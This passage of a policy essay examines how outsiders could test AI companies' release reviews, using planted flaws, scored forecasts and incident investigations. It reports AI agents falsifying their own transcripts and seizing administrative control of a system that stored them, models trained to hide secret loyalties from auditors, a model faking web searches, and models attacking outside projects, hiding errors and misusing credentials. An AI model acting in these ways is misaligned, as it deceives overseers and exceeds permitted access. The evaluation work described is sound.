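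The records may not be entirely reliable. Agents had tried to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale fakery in about 7% of them. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages for investigators, agents had gained administrative control of a system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

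The investigators also had far too much to read. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were longer than a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 50 hours to read a transcript of that length and more than 30 working years to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that took time to find, and it often adopted the attacking agents' point of view. METR did not catch it lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if it had.

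METR published a description of its methods, but not its code or the prompts it gave the model. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the analysis, even though they can see its weaknesses. An obvious improvement would be for a second team to analyse the same transcripts with a different company's model. More people would need access to the transcripts, but METR wouldn't have to publish them.

### What secrecy can justify

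Some secrets deserve protection. Step-by-step instructions for making a weapon and details of an unpatched security hole would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic's worry about speeding up its rivals is also reasonable.

However, a company can profit from withholding information that is also dangerous to share, and outsiders can't tell which reason matters more to the company. In November 2026, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment of its research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report. White said the redacted information was commercially very sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called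 this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

These reasons support keeping the evidence off the internet more strongly than they support letting only one outside organisation assess it. Parliamentary committees can take evidence in private, although a company might reasonably worry about leaks. Anthropic could instead let specialists at the UK's AI Security Institute, with which it already works, read the full assessment and tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. A second group of readers would be especially useful because METR found the evidence open to several interpretations.

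Secrecy can also be temporary. A training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in two years, and a security hole is much less dangerous once everyone has fixed it. A company could set a date for reviewing each redaction and explain any extension, as the open letter's time limit implies.

The need to protect details also does not excuse a public statement that is more confident than the private one. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly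 two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could have disclosed this uncertainty in August without revealing how it does its research.

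## Tests that tell safety from perceived legitimacy

Embedded evaluators can show whether a company's evidence supports a particular conclusion. The public also needs to know how much to rely on that company's approvals in general, including the many no outsider will investigate. That depends on how often the company approves unsafe models, and nobody can learn this from how fair or thorough the procedure looks.

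### Approval as a diagnostic test

An approval is reassuring only if the review process usually rejects unsafe systems, just as a negative medical test is reassuring only if the test usually detects the disease when it is present.

Suppose 1,000 models come up for release and 100 of them are unsafe. A strict board and a lax board each approve 98% of the safe models, but the strict board approves 20% of the unsafe ones and the lax board approves 90%.

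| | Lax board | Strict board |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models approved | 882 | 882 |
| Unsafe models approved | 90 | 20 |
| Safe models refused | 18 | 18 |
| Unsafe models refused | 10 | 80 |
| Chance that an approved model is unsafe | 9.3% | 2.2% |

Bayes' rule shows how much an approval adds to what people knew before. The odds that a model is unsafe start at 1 to 9, and an approval multiplies them by

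(share of unsafe models approved) / (share of safe models approved).

For the strict board, the multiplier is 0.20 / 0.98, or about 0.2, so its approval cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by about four-fifths. For the lax board, it is 0.90 / 0.98, or about 0.92, so its approval barely changes those odds. If a board approved safe and unsafe models equally often, the multiplier would be 1, and its approval would not be evidence of safety, however carefully its members followed the steps.

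The boards could publish identical policies, and even their records might not show which is stricter. The lax board has a 75% chance of approving ten models in a row and the strict board has a 36% chance, so someone has to measure the catch rate to distinguish them.

### Planting known flaws

The most direct test is to give reviewers cases with deliberately planted flaws. Investigators did this to three ethics boards in 2009. In 2023, GAO listed mock protocols among the methods the health department might use to measure boards' effectiveness. The department agreed with the recommendation, but mock protocols were not among the four approaches on the agenda of the webinar that OHRP and FDA held in response.

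For AI releases, an outside evaluator could prepare 40 files like those a company's decision-makers normally read. Twenty would be sound, and each of the others would contain a serious flaw, such as a summary that left out the worst transcripts, or a capability test that gave the model too little computing time to show what it could do. The evaluator would seal the list of flaws before the review so that nobody could change it afterwards. Reviewers would have to say what was wrong with a file, because otherwise they could get a perfect score on the flawed files by refusing everything. The sound files would show how often reviewers stop a safe model.

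If they caught 18 of the 20 flaws, their estimated catch rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. With the other figures from the example above, the chance that an approved model is unsafe could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.5%. Catching 90 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 82% to 95%. Even 20 flaws would easily be enough to distinguish the lax board, which would catch about 2, from the strict one, which would catch about 16.

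Researchers have begun to run such tests on AI auditors, which are AI systems that look for problems in other models. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes a blinded test with a sealed answer key. The researchers had reversed the effect of one variable, such as age, in each of eight models that predicted patients' outcomes. The auditor, which could only query the models for predictions, found seven of the flaws in all three of its runs and missed the eighth every time. The missed flaw changed patients' predictions less, on average, than any of the others. A separate audit script found all eight.

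The three runs always agreed, so counting 21 successes in 24 attempts would exaggerate the evidence. The evidence is closer to 7 successes in 8 attempts, which is compatible with a catch rate as low as about 47%.

How often an audit catches a flaw also depends heavily on how the model acquired it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which tried many pieces of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour by reading documents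 about it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing.

A company could game the test by choosing flaws that its reviewers are good at finding. Outsiders should therefore choose the flaws and publish results for each kind, so readers can see which kinds the reviewers miss.

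Testers also have to check that each planted flaw is really there. Before using 13 of the AuditBench models, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether each one showed its supposed behaviour clearly and much more often than an ordinary model did. Only seven passed. If the testers had counted all 13, an auditor who found all seven real flaws would have scored 54%.

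AI companies plant failures to test their monitors too. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that its most serious misbehaviour alert has gone off only by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor. But a good monitor does not guarantee a good decision, because executives can see an alert and release the model anyway. No company appears to have published how often the people who approve its releases catch planted failures.

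Senior staff would need weeks to review 40 realistic files. Slipping a few into their ordinary work each year would take less time and make it harder for reviewers to be unusually careful during the test. The evaluator would have to reveal each test file before anyone acted on it.

Testers can plant only the dangers they know about, so a high catch rate does not guarantee that reviewers will catch a new kind of failure. A low catch rate is still informative, because reviewers who miss familiar problems are unlikely to do better with unfamiliar ones. Testers can also make the flaws less predictable by using an incident that surprised one company to test reviewers at another, before the details become public.

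An open-ended search can sometimes find a problem that nobody has listed. OpenAI researchers found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have revealed "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. But the researchers already knew about the problem when they ran the search, and it was fairly common, so this is only limited evidence that the method would find a new and rare one.

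### Counting changed decisions

A review can also be judged by what it changes. Before the review begins, the team that wants to release a model would record the planned launch date, who will get access and which safeguards will be on. Someone outside the team would later compare this plan with what the company did. Blocking the release, or delaying it to repair a safeguard, should count for much more than new wording in the system card.

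Companies already disclose a few such changes. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards until staff had fixed it, but it did not say how much work this affected. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents. These were real changes, but the incidents seem to have prompted them, so a useful count would separate changes that reviewers asked for from those forced by outside events.

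It should also name the decisions affected. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company's simulations have informed "mitigations and deployment decisions", but gives no example of a release they changed.

Counting changes takes little work, since companies already have most of the documents, but the count is easy to game. A team could ask for a launch date two weeks before its real target, so that the reviewers can "delay" the release to the date the team wanted. Reviewers could raise their own count by asking for many trivial changes.

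A review that refuses few models may still be useful. Engineers who expect a strict review may fix problems beforehand, which is one of the best things a review can achieve. Suppose they do this so well that only 1% of the models reaching the strict board are unsafe. The board would then refuse about 2.8% of models, almost the same share as the lax board refuses when 10% are unsafe. But only 0.2% of the models the strict board approves would be unsafe, compared with 9.3% of those the lax board approves.

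A company that rarely refuses a release may be right to credit good preparation, but it should be able to show this. It could record the release plan when testing starts, rather than when the formal review starts, and ask engineers which later changes they made because they expected reviewers to object. Testing whether reviewers catch deliberately planted flaws would be more convincing, because the company's engineers would have had no chance to fix those flaws before the review.

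### Publishing forecasts and scoring them

Companies could also publish forecasts before a release and let others score them afterwards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that an international risk assessment standard already stresses comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy for events that either happen or don't. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a company forecasts a 10% chance that somebody will publish a reliable way around its biology safeguards within three months. The company scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if nobody does and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if somebody does. Lower scores are better, and a company should be judged on its average over many forecasts.

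Understating a risk makes the expected score worse. If the true chance is 30%, a company that says 30% can expect a score of 0.21, while one that says 10% can expect 0.25.

OpenAI has tried something similar with rates of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took people's conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies was the forecast. The researchers then used the same grader on real conversations with the newer model.

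When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. One of OpenAI's usual tests uses prompts that had caused trouble before and covers only forbidden content, such as sexual material. On those kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a problem that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15.

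However, for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each problem would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, about what chance would produce. Among the kinds whose rates changed a lot, it was closer for 8 out of 11, but nobody knows in advance which ones will change. A published forecast should therefore always come with a simple baseline, so that readers can tell whether it is more accurate than an ordinary guess.

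The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues expected 1.7 times per 100,000 replies but which occurred 35.2 times, about 21 times the forecast. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and estimated that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched perfectly. Scoring the forecasts therefore helped them identify which part of the method to repair.

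The researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results, but they used an improvement to their method made after GPT-5.4 came out, so the predictions were not quite forecasts. Readers have to trust that the researchers did not look at the results first, and nobody outside OpenAI could have used the predictions on launch day.

OpenAI came closer to a true public forecast with GPT-6 Astra. The company simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and published the results with the model. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI also published the count from the same number of similar real tasks, anyone could score the forecast. A count between roughly 20 and 50 would fit it, while 100 would not. The real count might be higher because Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8%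 for Sol. But when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had less than half as many serious flags as Sol.

A company can improve its score by forecasting only easy things or by changing the grader after the release, so outsiders should choose some of the questions and the company should settle the measurement method in advance. Outsiders can also make their own forecasts. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of OpenAI's recent private ones, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI warns that people now use AI differently, so old conversations may not reveal the same failures. Outsiders also depend on the company for the real rates needed to score any forecast.

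Building a realistic simulation takes a lot of engineering, especially for models that edit files or use websites, but a company can reuse most of it for the next model.

Scoring works badly for rare disasters. If one company puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 100,000, and none occurs, both get almost perfect Brier scores. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

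A company can forecast the steps that would come before a disaster, such as how soon somebody will get past a safeguard and how long staff will take to notice. If it is repeatedly overconfident about these, people have good reason to distrust its estimate for the disaster itself. Good forecasts of common failures are much weaker evidence that its disaster estimate is reliable, because a rare failure may have quite different causes.

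### Asking what the reviewers knew

After an incident, investigators can ask whether the people who approved the model had information that might have prevented the incident, and what they did with it. The answer suggests what to fix. If nobody had the information, the company needs better tests. If an engineer had it but the decision-makers never heard it, the company needs better reporting. If the decision-makers had it and dismissed it, the problem is their judgement or incentives.

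Anthropic's account of the Claude Mythos 5 incident contains enough detail to try this. The version it released had a slightly lower alignment score. The company reasonably discounted this weak warning, but it lacked the test that might have made the warning strong. An obvious fix would be to require more testing whenever a weak warning concerns a severe kind of failure.

For GPT-6 Astra, some of the record is public before any incident. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model in hard simulated hacking exercises where it seemed to have internet access by accident. OpenAI reports that when the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use, this fell to 2 of 500. If Astra ever attacks a real project, investigators will already know that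 OpenAI had a warning and can start by examining how the company responded.

The same questions apply to decisions made before release. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and introduced a process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). All six cases involved unreleased models during training or testing, but someone had still decided it was safe to run them.

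These investigations take skilled people's time, and their findings could help someone sue the company. The legal risk gives staff a reason not to write down their doubts, so that nobody appears in the record to have known about the problem. A company can also define "incident" narrowly or let the people who approved the model investigate themselves. American aviation avoids self-investigation by having the National Transportation Safety Board investigate crashes while a different agency certifies aircraft.

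Studying only failures can also make reviewers look worse than they were. A warning that preceded an incident is weaker evidence against them if similar warnings preceded nine harmless releases. Investigators should therefore examine some uneventful releases in the same way, which would also reveal cases where the company was lucky.

### Comparing companies and periods

If one company starts requiring an independent safety review and another doesn't, researchers can compare how the incident rate changes at each. If serious incidents fall from 10 to 6 per million tasks at the company with the new review, and from 10 to 7 at the other, the review may explain a fall of about 1, while better models or other changes across the industry probably explain the other 3. Researchers who compared only the first company's rates before and after the change would have attributed all 4 to the review.

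New laws will create chances to run such tests. For instance, Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and researchers could check whether incidents fall faster at developers covered by the law than at others. They would need to start collecting incident data well before then. The law covers only large developers, so the two groups would also differ in other ways.

With so few companies, ordinary variation could easily hide the effect of a better review. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's life than from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions explain some of this variation, so a drop in misbehaviour in the month after a new review began might have nothing to do with the review.

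Companies can also make such comparisons difficult, deliberately or not, by changing what they count. OpenAI expanded its list of the kinds of misalignment it tracks in coding work from 6 to 11. That gives a fuller picture of its newer models, but a rise in the total might only reflect the longer list. To keep the figures comparable, a company can publish both the old and new measures for a few releases.

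Sending the same planted flaws to several companies' reviewers would be a cheaper and cleaner comparison, because differences in catch rates could not come from differences in the companies' models.

### Measuring trust separately

A survey of whether people trust the company measures none of the things these methods measure. A company that measured only trust might present a rise in trust as proof that its reviews work.

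A survey experiment could show what people's trust depends on. Researchers would randomly give each respondent one of four short descriptions of an AI company. Each description would give either a full or a sketchy account of how the company approves models, and state that its reviewers had caught either 18 or 4 of 20 planted flaws. If the full account raised trust a lot and the catch rate barely affected it, people would be judging the company by its procedure. The voice experiments suggest that procedure would have some effect. A few hundred respondents could detect large effects. The main ways to game the survey would be to choose flattering wording or to ask only the company's customers.

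Once somebody has measured both trust and safety, each combination calls for a different response.

| Safety | Trust | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | People stop checking, although the next model may be worse | Repeat the tests for each new model and publish the results |
| High | Low | People avoid or block a useful model | Let outsiders whom the critics respect examine the evidence, and give people a say |
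| Low | High | People rely on a dangerous model | Restrict or withdraw the model, warn its users and repair the review |
| Low | Low | Users may stay away, but bystanders are still at risk | Restrict the model and repair the review before trying to win trust |

Low safety with high trust is the most dangerous combination, because few people complain and the company has little reason to look for a problem. A public consultation could make matters worse by increasing trust further. Telling the public about a low catch rate would rightly reduce their trust.

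When people distrust a safe model, the company needs to find out why. Better evidence may persuade people who doubt the test results, but it will do little for those who think a private company has no right to impose the risk on them, however small. They object to the company making the decision for them, and only a real share in the decision can answer that objection. Distrusting a safe model can also be sensible if the company has kept the evidence to itself.

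Often nobody will know whether safety is high or low, because nobody has measured the catch rate. The company should then limit access to the model's most dangerous abilities and avoid reassuring the public until it has some results. People will have gone without some of the model's abilities for a while if it turns out to be safe, but fewer will have relied on an approval that meant very little if it turns out not to be.
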